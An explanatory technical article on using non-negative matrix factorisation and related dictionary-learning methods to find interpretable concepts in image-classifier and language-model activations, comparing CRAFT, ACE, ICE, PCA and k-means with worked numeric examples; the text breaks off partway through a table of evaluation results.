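# Finding concepts in non-negative neural activations by dictionary learning, and choosing the settings

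## What it means to split a network's activations into concepts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of numerical steps. The numbers produced along the way, called activations, carry the information that later steps use, but they come as long, unlabelled lists that are very hard for a person to interpret. Dictionary learning is a family of methods that express each list as a sum of recurring patterns from a fixed collection, the dictionary, in the hope that each pattern stands for something a person can recognise. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, did this for photographs that an image classifier labels "chain saw". Without specifying any concepts in advance, they found patterns that seem to correspond to the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

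### Layers, neurons and the cut

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input. In many image classifiers the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, x), which leaves 2.5 unchanged and turns −3 into 0. A layer that ends in a ReLU therefore never outputs a negative number. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) pointed to this property in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, when they applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the activations of a trained network. NMF is a form of dictionary learning that allows no negative numbers in its patterns or its sums.

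To study one layer, we split the classifier f at that layer into two parts, h and g, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The first part, h, turns an input x into a list of p activations, a = h(x), one per neuron. The second part, g, turns that list into a score for each class. The split doesn't change the network. It is useful because g accepts any list of p numbers, whether or not a real image produced it. We can therefore rebuild a from a handful of concepts and feed the result to g to check whether the prediction stays the same, or remove one concept and see how the scores change.

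### One equation and a small example

Run n samples through h and stack the n lists as the rows of a table A, with n rows and p columns. What counts as a sample varies. In CRAFT it is a crop of an image. Collins and colleagues use single positions in the coarse grid that a convolutional network lays over an image, so one image gives many rows. In a language model a sample is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Whatever the rows are, every method in the family approximates the table as a product of two others:

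A ≈ UVᵀ

V, the dictionary, has p rows and k columns. Each column is one concept, written as p numbers, one for each neuron. U, which holds the coefficients, has n rows and k columns, and the entry in row i and column j gives the strength of concept j in sample i. The raised T means that V's rows and columns are swapped in the product. For a single sample, the equation is a weighted sum, a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ.

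Take a layer of three neurons and a dictionary of two concepts, v₁ = (2, 1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 2). Four samples contain them in different amounts:

| Sample | Coefficient of v₁ | Coefficient of v₂ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The two middle columns are U and the last three are A. The fourth row is two parts of the first concept plus one part of the second, or 2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 2) = (4, 3, 2). The fit is exact only because we computed the activations from the concepts. In practice, we have only A, must find both U and V, and accept some distance between A and UVᵀ, called the reconstruction error.

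The length of a concept vector is arbitrary. Doubling v₁ to (4, 2, 0) and halving its coefficients gives the same A, so a coefficient of 2 means only that the concept is twice as strong as in sample 1. This is why researchers speak of concept *directions*.

### What makes a direction a concept

Researchers have not agreed on a strict definition of a concept. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) uses "concept" for any notion that natural language can describe and "concept vector" for its counterpart inside the network. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) say that a precise definition is not easy to give and list properties instead: examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, resemble one another, differ from examples of other concepts, and matter to the prediction.

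In dictionary learning, a concept is initially just a column of V. A person names it afterwards, usually by sorting the samples by their coefficient for that column and looking at those with the highest values. For v₁ in the example, that means looking at sample 4 first, then at samples 1 and 3. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, shows examples from the twenty texts that activate each direction most strongly. For one direction, those texts all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which makes it fairly easy to label.

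The right label is often less clear-cut. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe groups of image pieces in one word, 56% on average gave the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both answers fit the pictures, and the factorisation gives no basis for choosing between them. A label is a hypothesis about a direction, and a different set of samples could overturn it.

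The equation also assumes what the field calls the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this as the hypothesis that a layer's activations are approximately a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the value of some interpretable property of the input. If a network stored a property in another shape, such as along a curve, A ≈ UVᵀ could still fit the activations fairly well while splitting that property into pieces.

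### Why not read the neurons one at a time

If every neuron stood for exactly one concept, the neurons would already form a dictionary and there would be no need to learn one. In the small example, neuron 1 is active only when the first concept is present, and neuron 3 only when the second is. But neuron 2 is active for either concept. Its activation is 1 in both sample 1 and sample 2, which have no concept in common, so its activation alone isn't enough to tell the two samples apart.

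Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it is active for several unrelated concepts. The best-known example is an image-classifier neuron that is active on both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share neurons. Shi and colleagues work through a case with two neurons and three concepts, represented by directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength t, then measuring the activations along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strength for each concept. If all three concepts are present equally, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as when none is present. Sharing neurons therefore works as long as the concepts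 seldom occur together.

This form of the trick requires directions that point partly against each other. Two directions without negative entries cannot do that, so the trick does not work on the outputs of a ReLU layer. However, researchers usually run NMF on one class of images at a time. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) note in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the combined dictionaries of all the classes typically hold more concepts than the layer has neurons.

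A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition, though. Shi and colleagues take two concepts, each on its own neuron, and rotate both directions by 45°. Each neuron is then active for both concepts, but there are still only two concepts for two neurons, their directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers everything. A dictionary would help here too, but only by finding the right axes.

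In 2026, researchers began to dispute how bad the problem is in real networks. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence, including a circuit that Cammarata had helped find. That evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations counted separately) have one main job, but acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing.

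Part of the disagreement is over whether to look only at what activates a neuron or also at what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both in a language model. One of their neurons is active on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", though it would seem to mix unrelated concepts if one looked only at the questions. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

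Even when individual neurons are clean, too many can be active to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that this leaves 320 active neurons per layer for every token. The reply also tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

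Dictionaries do not obviously give shorter descriptions of a language model's activations than neurons do. Templeton and colleagues report only that fewer than 300 concepts were active on an average token in the one layer they studied. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders. This newer evidence weakens the old argument that neurons are unreadable, at least for language models. It has less effect on the practical case for factorising one class of images, where the result is a list like the six items for "chain saw" and the alternative is several hundred neurons.

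### From labelled concepts to learned dictionaries

By Schwalbe's account, researchers first visualised individual neurons and filters, and in 2017 began matching single filters to concepts from a labelled set of images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) moved from single units to directions. It introduced TCAV, which tests how much a chosen concept affects a prediction. A user collects examples of a concept such as stripes (30 images could be enough) and some random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. Kim and colleagues warned that even a random set of images yields a direction this way. Another drawback is that users can test only concepts that someone has already thought of.

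Methods without labels followed quickly. In 2018, Collins and colleagues factorised activations with NMF and got directions that picked out pyramids and parts of the Taj Mahal, neither of which was among the classes the network had learned. They believed they were the first to apply NMF to a trained network, but *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) credits Chris Olah and colleagues with the same idea, also in 2018. ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, cuts the images of a class into segments, runs each segment through the network and clusters the activations. Ghorbani's team found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, which shows why people want such tools. They then checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

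ACE puts each segment into one cluster or discards it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the clusters with NMF in ICE, which gives every concept a graded coefficient and lets researchers reconstruct the activations from the concepts and measure what was lost. CRAFT kept NMF and applied it to image crops. Meanwhile, researchers working on language models adopted the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a few concepts in a very large dictionary. An Anthropic team used one on a one-layer model in 2023, and Templeton and colleagues scaled the method to a dictionary of 34 million concepts in 2024.

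These papers use different letters, and some of the clashes are nasty:

| Method | Source | Activations | Coefficients | Directions | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unifying framework | Fel and colleagues | A | U | V | k |
| Deep Feature Factorization | Collins and colleagues | A | H | W | k |
| ICE | Zhang and colleagues | V | S | P | c′ |
| CRAFT | Fel and colleagues | A | U | W | r |
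| Sparse autoencoder | Templeton and colleagues | x | f | W with the label "dec" | F |

In the ICE paper V is the data and U is the leftover error, and the CRAFT paper swaps g and h. The letters in the first row come from the 2023 framework paper, in which Fel and colleagues observed that the unsupervised methods all solve the same problem, which is to find the U and V whose product is closest to A, measured by squared error. The methods differ in the constraints they put on U and V, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of choosing a constraint. Clustering allows only one concept per sample. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, requires the directions to be at right angles to one another, NMF rules out negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder uses a network to compute the coefficients and limits how many of them can be non-zero. Some methods fit the framework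 only approximately. ACE discards outlying segments before it reports anything, and the autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues add a constant to the sum and penalise large coefficients instead of setting a hard limit on how many are non-zero.

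## Choosing the layer and the inputs

A factorisation can only find concepts that are present in the table A. To build A, a researcher has to decide which images to use, how to cut them up, whether to keep track of positions, and where to split the network. CRAFT specifies all four choices, and the older methods ACE and ICE differ from it.

### Selecting the images

To explain the class "shovel" with CRAFT, Fel and colleagues collect the images that the classifier assigns to "shovel", whatever their true labels. They want to understand the model rather than the people who labelled the data, and they warn that using only correctly classified images can hide biases and failures. In one of their examples, the network ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. They used CRAFT to trace the error to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". Many photographs of shovels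 show people in ski pants clearing snow, and the astronaut's trousers look similar.

A dictionary built only from correct shovel photographs would probably have contained ski pants too. The choice of images matters more when a mistake depends on something absent from the correct images, because a dictionary built only from those would have no direction of its own for it. CRAFT's rule also leaves shovels that the model misclassifies out of the table for "shovel". If the model takes a shovel for a broom, the image goes into the table for "broom", so someone who wants to know why the model misses shovels has to look there.

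For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues draw 50 training images from each class. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025), a variant of NMF that also tries to preserve the model's predictions, uses at least 1,000 correctly classified images per class. In one experiment, this restriction means that the model starts with 100% accuracy, so any error after reconstruction must come from the reconstruction. This is a good way to test a factorisation, but it excludes the misclassified images, which a person debugging the model most wants to see.

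### Cutting the images into pieces

A photograph of a shovel may also show hands, snow and a driveway, and using one row of activations per photograph would mix them all. CRAFT therefore cuts each image into rectangular crops and enlarges each crop to the network's input size. Fel and colleagues justify this by noting that modern training routines for image classifiers already include crops, so a crop is a fairly ordinary input for the model.

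ACE uses segments instead. Ghorbani and colleagues run a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels into patches, three times per image, to get 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to capture whole objects and the small ones parts or textures. Fifty images of a class give 7,250 segments. Since a segment has an irregular outline and the network needs a full rectangle, they fill the rest of the rectangle with a uniform grey that the network receives as zero.

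Fel and colleagues object that this filler can bias the concepts. This could happen because the border between segment and filler adds an edge that was not in the photograph, and a long, thin segment brings in more grey than a compact one. Segments could then be grouped by shape instead of content.

There is little evidence that this does much harm in practice. The CRAFT paper compares the two methods' concepts by eye for three classes. Bhusal and colleagues ran ACE on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how quickly the model's accuracy recovered as they added concepts back, most important first. ACE scored 0.69 and CRAFT 0.93. When they removed concepts instead, ACE scored 0.51, well below CRAFT's 0.75 but slightly above ICE's 0.48, although ICE uses no filler. Unlike CRAFT, ACE also clusters its samples, so we can't isolate the effect of the grey filler from these scores.

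People could still recognise the groups despite the filler. Ghorbani and colleagues showed about 30 participants six images at a time and asked which one didn't belong. The participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. This result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster and discards whole clusters that are too rare. It still returns some groups that make little sense and some apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea.

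Crops avoid the filler but include whatever is next to the object. NMF can handle this better than clustering because it can represent a row as a sum of several concepts.

The size of the crop matters too. Bhusal and colleagues varied it on two sets of photographs and found that crops larger than 60 pixels on a side gave better results on all their measures, which included faithfulness to the model and how few concepts accounted for most of the importance. Larger crops are also coarser and lose fine detail. They settled on 64 pixels, as in earlier work. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size, such a crop covers about 8% of the area, and CRAFT would enlarge it 3.5 times in each direction. The experiment didn't test which size people find easiest to interpret, because the measures all concern the model's behaviour. It would be sensible to try more than one size for a class recognised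 by small parts.

### Averaging over positions

For a 224 × 224-pixel image, the last block of ResNet50 outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 activations at each position. CRAFT averages these over the 49 positions, so each crop becomes a single row of 2,048 numbers. Stacking the rows of all n crops gives the matrix A.

Take the three-neuron layer from before, with v₁ = (2, 1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 2), and a crop with only four positions. Two positions contain the first concept at strength 1, one contains the second, and one is empty:

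- sum over positions: 2·(2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) + (0, 0, 0) = (4, 3, 2)
- average: (1, 0.75, 0.5) = 0.5·v₁ + 0.25·v₂

Averaging over positions also averages the coefficients, so A ≈ UVᵀ still holds. However, the new coefficients mix strength with area. A concept at strength 2 in only one of four positions gives the same row as that concept at strength 0.5 in all four. Averaging can also make two concepts impossible to separate. If every crop contained the two concepts in this 2:1 ratio, all the rows would point along (4, 3, 2) and no method could recover v₁ and v₂ from them, although the separate positions would still show both.

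In ICE, Zhang and colleagues run whole images through the network and make each grid position its own row, so n images with h × w positions give n·h·w rows. These rows can share a table because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, which makes the activations at different positions comparable. ICE needs no cropping, and heatmaps take little extra work, since putting a concept's coefficients back on the grid shows where they are high. Averaging over positions discards the location, so CRAFT needs an extra procedure to recover it.

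Fel and colleagues count ICE's choice as a drawback because they think it yields localised concepts, so that grass at the bottom of an image is a different concept from grass at the top. This is hard to reconcile with how ICE builds its table. A row holds one number per neuron and no coordinates, and shared weights should give similar grass a similar row wherever it is. Position can still affect a row, since the row also reflects its surroundings and the image border, but the argument needs a measurement of this effect, which the CRAFT paper doesn't include. There is a safer case for averaging. Each row then corresponds to a crop that a person can look at, and in networks like ResNet50 the final classifier also works on averaged activations.

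### One dictionary per class, or one for everything

ACE, ICE and CRAFT all learn a new set of concepts for each class. Given a list of classes, the CRAFT tool in Xplique, a software library documented by Fel and colleagues, also creates one extractor per class. Images of one class have a lot in common, so a short list of concepts can describe them reasonably well, and a person can compare crops that differ in only a few ways.

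When each class has its own dictionary, the method doesn't match concepts across classes, such as the grass found for one breed of dog and the grass found for another. At CRAFT's usual 25 concepts per class, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would give 25,000 directions, many of them near-copies. This makes it awkward to study why a model confuses two classes, or to count how many different concepts a layer holds.

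A single dictionary for all the data would solve the matching problem, but it would have to be much larger. The last layers of a classifier group images by class, so most concepts in a small dictionary would probably distinguish the classes, and few would describe the parts within each class. In their 2023 framework paper, Fel and colleagues say they think PCA's orthogonal directions are a poor fit for the images of a single class but may be of interest for studying all classes at once. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on language models usually want one dictionary for all the data.

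### Which layer to use

Early layers of an image classifier respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, and later ones to parts and objects. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3 and chose "mixed_8" as the best compromise between the two. Zhang and colleagues prefer the last layer before the final averaging because only an average and one weighted sum come after it, so a concept adds to the class score at the same rate in every image. In earlier layers, the rate changes from image to image, so a single figure for it is only an average.

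In the 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues compared the four blocks of ResNet50. They took ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each and extracted concepts at every block by PCA, NMF and clustering. They measured reconstruction error, sparsity and stability across subsets of the data, and used two further measures to check that the reconstructed activations resemble real ones. Overall, the last block tended to score best. They also tested eight ways of estimating how important a concept is to the model, and on average the estimates were more faithful towards the end of the network.

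These results are a good reason to start at the last block, but they don't show that its concepts are the most meaningful. Importance is easier to estimate there partly because so little of the network comes after it. The extraction measures give better scores to activations that are simple to summarise, and nobody asked people to judge the concepts from different blocks.

Fel and colleagues themselves also raise a more basic objection in the CRAFT paper. A classifier has to bring all the images of a class together by its final layer, so it gradually merges things that were separate earlier. Suppose a later layer keeps only the sum of neurons 1 and 3 from the small example. Sample 1, which contains only the first concept, gives 2 + 0 = 2, and sample 2, which contains only the second, gives 0 + 2 = 2. No factorisation of the later layer can separate them, although they are easy to separate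 in the earlier layer. Such merging would also make activations easier to reconstruct from a few directions, so it could partly explain a low reconstruction error at the last block.

NMF needs non-negative activations at any layer. In the Xplique documentation, Fel and colleagues warn users to check this, and strongly recommend splitting the network before the global average pooling (the averaging step described above) if it has one. One line of code can do the check by finding the smallest entry of A. Zeros are fine, since a ReLU produces many of them. A negative value often means that the split is just before the ReLU, and moving it to just after the ReLU fixes the problem. Some layers have no ReLU to move past, and they need a different method.

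### Going back a layer for unclear concepts

CRAFT's answer to merging is to factorise more than once, and its authors call this recursion. They start near the end of the network and go back only for concepts that remain hard to understand. For such a concept j, the procedure is:

1. Sort the crops by their coefficient for concept j, which is column j of U.
2. Keep the top 10%.
3. Run those crops through the network again, but stop at an earlier layer.
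4. Apply NMF to the new activations. The resulting directions are sub-concepts of j.

With 2,000 crops, the second factorisation has 200 and a third would have only 20, so the data quickly runs out. The cut-off also keeps a tenth of the crops however rare the concept is, so for a rare concept, many of the crops that pass may barely contain it. Fel and colleagues criticise earlier methods for making the user choose a layer in advance. Recursion makes that choice matter less, but someone still has to decide which concepts are unclear and how far back to go.

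Seventy-three unpaid volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning, took part in tests of the sub-concepts. In the first test, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that came from a different concept. Each person did 15 rounds with concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Group | Concepts | Sub-concepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
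| 36 experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| 37 lay people | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

Both groups did far better than chance, so the concepts are fairly coherent even before recursion. The gain from recursion is small. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if sub-concepts were no easier. Only the lay people's gain is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would not be significant at 0.025, the threshold after a simple correction for testing two groups.

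The second test gave a much clearer result. Participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups suited it better. Experts picked the sub-concept 76.1% of the time and lay people 75.0%, where guessing would give 50% (p < 0.001 for both). But a narrower group will usually look more like any one of its members, however it was made. Neither test included the obvious control of factorising the same 10% of crops again at the *same* layer, so we can't tell how much of the preference comes from using the earlier layer and how much from splitting a group into smaller ones.

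## Why non-negativity is imposed, and how it compares with clustering and PCA

K-means clustering, PCA and NMF all minimise the same quantity, ‖A − UVᵀ‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of UVᵀ. Fel and colleagues write the constraints that set the methods apart as rules for U and V:

| Method | Rule for the coefficients U | Rule for the dictionary V |
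|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | none |
| PCA | none | columns at right angles and of length 1 (VᵀV = I) |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries |

PCA normally starts by subtracting the average row of A from every row. The formula above describes the uncentred version, which skips that step and is easier to compare with NMF.

### How NMF relates to clustering

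K-means assigns each sample to the nearest of k centres. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, show that this is a form of matrix factorisation. Each row of U has a 1 for the sample's cluster j and zeros elsewhere, so the rebuilt row is vⱼ, the centre of that cluster, and the error is the squared distance from the sample to the centre. Letting the coefficients take any non-negative value generally gives a closer fit.

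If A has no negative entries, the best NMF solution can't have a larger error than k-means or a smaller one than uncentred PCA for the same k. Each k-means cluster centre is an average of rows of A, so the centres have no negative entries either, and every k-means solution is also a permitted NMF solution. Uncentred PCA has the smallest error that any k directions can achieve.

Adding an orthogonality condition to NMF turns it back into clustering, but sources differ on which factor the condition applies to. Fel and colleagues put it on the dictionary, as VVᵀ = I. *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2005) correctly puts it on the factor with one row per sample, which is U in the notation used here. If two columns of U are orthogonal, the products of their entries add up to zero over all samples. None of those products can be negative,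 so each must be zero, and no sample can contain both concepts. Making the columns of V orthogonal would instead mean that no *neuron* could belong to two concepts, which groups the neurons but still lets a sample contain several concepts. VVᵀ = I is also impossible as written whenever there are fewer concepts than neurons, because k directions cannot span a space of p dimensions.

Even with the condition on U, the factorization doesn't match k-means exactly. In *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering* (Pompili, Gillis and colleagues, 2012), the non-zero coefficients within a cluster can differ in size, so rows that point in the same direction, such as (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0), always go together, with strengths 1 and 2. K-means groups by distance and may separate them. The two methods match exactly only if all the non-zero coefficients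 of a concept are also equal. Ding and colleagues assume this in their proof by taking the coefficients to be 0 or 1. For activations, grouping by direction is usually better, since strong and weak instances of a concept are the same concept.

### The three methods on the small example

The four samples of the running example were (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2), (2, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2). With k = 2, the methods give:

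| Method | One concept | The other concept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) | (4, 3, 2) | 6 |
| PCA, uncentred | (1, 0.82, 0.64) | (1, −0.17, −1.35) | 0 |
| NMF | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | 0 |

(The PCA directions are scaled here so that their first entry is 1.)

K-means gives sample 4 its own cluster because its activations are large. It groups the other three together, although samples 1 and 2 have no concept in common. Neither cluster centre resembles v₁ or v₂. The error is 6, about 12% of A's total squared size of 51.

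PCA reconstructs the table exactly, but its directions are not v₁ and v₂. Sample 2 contains only v₂, yet PCA represents it as 1.01 times the first direction minus 1.01 times the second. Neuron 1 comes out at zero because the two contributions cancel. PCA could not have returned v₁ and v₂, because its directions must be at right angles, and v₁ and v₂ are not, since they share neuron 2.

The negative entries in PCA's second direction are unavoidable. The leading direction of a non-negative table can always be written without negative entries, and in the example all three of its entries are positive. Any direction at right angles to it must then mix positive and negative entries, because the products of matching entries have to add up to zero. In real activations too, if every neuron has a non-zero entry in the leading direction, every later PCA concept raises some neurons and lowers others.

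NMF returns the two original concepts, apart from their arbitrary lengths.

### What ruling out negative numbers achieves

NMF can add concepts together but cannot subtract them, which is the argument for why it favours parts over wholes. A direction for a whole dog would not fit a photograph showing only the head, because no other concept could remove the body. Separate directions for the head and body would fit both that photograph and one of the whole dog. This argument does not apply to PCA, which can start from an average dog and add or subtract corrections.

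Non-negativity also produces coefficients that are exactly zero. Suppose a fifth sample is (4, 1.5, 0), a slightly distorted version of 2·v₁ = (4, 2, 0). Ordinary least squares with v₁ and v₂ gives coefficients of 1.92 and −0.08. The negative coefficient only helps fit the distortion. NMF doesn't allow negative coefficients, so the coefficient of v₂ becomes 0 and that of v₁ becomes 1.9. The fit is slightly worse, but the description uses one concept instead of two.

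Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, found a related effect when they trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, from scratch with a ReLU on its output and a much wider output. With the ReLU, the number of active features levelled off as the output grew, which shows that zeros can become very common without any explicit penalty on activity. Without it, every feature stayed active at every width, as expected, because an unconstrained number is almost never exactly zero. In their larger model, only 0.66% of 55,296 features were active, and average accuracy on six image classification benchmarks was 75.6%, against 75.1% for the ordinary version. At the original width, however, adding the ReLU made the model less accurate. Since Qin and colleagues changed the network itself, their results support the general idea of imposing non-negativity more than they support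 using NMF on a finished model.

The rebuilt activations also stay within the range that a ReLU layer can output, because sums and products of non-negative numbers are never negative. This matters most when a researcher removes a concept to see how the prediction changes. Removing v₂ from sample 4 leaves (4, 2, 0), which the layer could plausibly produce. Removing PCA's first direction from sample 1 leaves (0.64, −0.11, −0.86). The later part of the network, g, never received negative inputs from this layer in training, so its response to them is weak evidence of how the model normally works. A non-negative row can still be unrealistic, for instance if it combines concepts that never occur together.

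### The concepts as the edges of a cone

Each sample can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Non-negative activations all lie in the positive orthant, the part of that space where every coordinate is zero or more. The non-negative combinations of a dictionary's concepts form a cone with its tip at the origin and the concepts along its edges. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) calls this the concept cone.

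Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* describes NMF as the search for a cone with k edges that contains the data and lies inside the positive orthant. In the small example, the cone is a flat wedge between v₁ and v₂. Samples 1 and 2 lie on its two edges, and samples 3 and 4 lie between them. Narrowing the wedge would exclude sample 1 or sample 2, and widening it would take it outside the orthant, because each edge already lies on a wall of the orthant, where one neuron is zero. NMF therefore has only one exact answer here, but real data often allows several cones.

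K-means replaces the cone with k separate points. PCA allows negative coefficients, so it covers the whole subspace spanned by its directions, on both sides of the origin. PCA's negative coefficients contradict Rocchi and colleagues' statement that all the methods they list have non-negative coefficients, because their list includes PCA as the version with orthogonal directions. A concept cone describes PCA only if one adds the opposite of each direction as an extra edge.

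Rocchi and colleagues use the cone to compare dictionaries. They count a concept from one method as recoverable from another if it lies inside the other's cone. The k-means centre (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) is recoverable from the NMF dictionary, since it equals two thirds of v₁ plus two thirds of v₂, but PCA's second direction is not. Recoverability alone is weak evidence, because a wide enough cone contains almost anything. For example, a dictionary made of the individual neurons spans the entire positive orthant, so every non-negative concept is recoverable from it. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also check how few directions the recovery needs.

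### Where the argument breaks down

Non-negativity favours parts but doesn't guarantee them. Ding and colleagues ran NMF with 16 directions on a set of face photographs and a set of digit images, twice each from different random starts. Many of the directions looked like complete faces or digits instead of parts such as noses or strokes. They concluded that NMF behaved much like soft clustering, in which a sample can belong partly to several groups. The constraint allows a direction to be a whole face, since a face image has no negative pixels. If the number of directions, k, is small compared with the variety in the data, a few typical faces may fit the data better than a few facial parts.

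Donoho and Stodden worked out conditions under which NMF must find the true parts:

- Each image is a sum of non-negative parts.
- Each part, in each of its positions, has a pixel that nothing else affects.
- The data contains every combination of parts and positions.

In a test on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions, NMF recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position. But faint copies of the torso appeared in several of the recovered limbs, because the torso was the same in every drawing and the data therefore didn't determine which limb it belonged to.

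Activations are unlikely to meet these conditions. Each concept would need a private neuron instead of a private pixel, as v₁ has in neuron 1 and v₂ in neuron 3. A layer with many polysemantic neurons may not provide one. Seeing every combination of concepts is also not feasible, since 25 concepts that can each be present or absent have more than 33 million combinations. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so NMF may still find good concepts when they are not met, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

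Any table built from one class has a counterpart to the torso, such as the dog's head that appears in almost every photograph of a dog. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA may miss such a concept, because it finds directions of variation and the head hardly varies. Ordinary PCA subtracts the average row, which would contain most of the head's contribution. NMF subtracts no average, so it must represent the head in its concepts. This is an advantage, but the stick-figure results suggest that NMF may spread the head over several concepts.

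Non-negativity doesn't guarantee zero coefficients either. A sample that contains every concept has no zero coefficients, as with samples 3 and 4 in the example. CRAFT's averaging over positions probably makes such samples more common, because a concept then counts as present if it occurs anywhere in the crop.

A more basic limit is that NMF cannot represent a concept as the *absence* of something. Suppose the network lowers neuron 2 when a feature is missing, so that a sample with v₁ at strength 1 gives (2, 0, 0) instead of (2, 1, 0). A dictionary that allows negative numbers could contain v₁ and a direction (0, −1, 0) meaning "feature missing". NMF would have to split v₁ into (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the absence would appear only as a zero coefficient on the second. That is often a good description, but it works only if the feature is present in some of the samples. If a classifier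 recognises boats partly because they have no wheels, a table built only from boats contains hardly any wheels, so NMF finds no wheel concept whose absence could appear in the explanation.

### Five ways to score a dictionary

Besides comparing the blocks of ResNet50, Fel and colleagues compared the methods on the layer before the final classification in three image networks: EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They again used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so most of these were presumably crops. The five measures work as follows:

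- **Relative error** is the distance between A and UVᵀ divided by the size of A.
- **Sparsity** describes how many of a sample's k coefficients are zero.
- **Stability** compares dictionaries learned from different subsets of 1,000 images. An algorithm pairs up the concepts of two dictionaries so that the pairs are as similar as possible, and the score depends on the angles between the paired directions.
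- **Distribution distance**, which they label FID, compares the rebuilt rows as a group with the original rows as a group. It is the average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other, using the cheapest plan (the 1-Wasserstein distance).
- **The out-of-distribution (OOD) score** takes each rebuilt row and measures how far it is from the nearest original row.

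Each cell below gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. Lower is better except for sparsity.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
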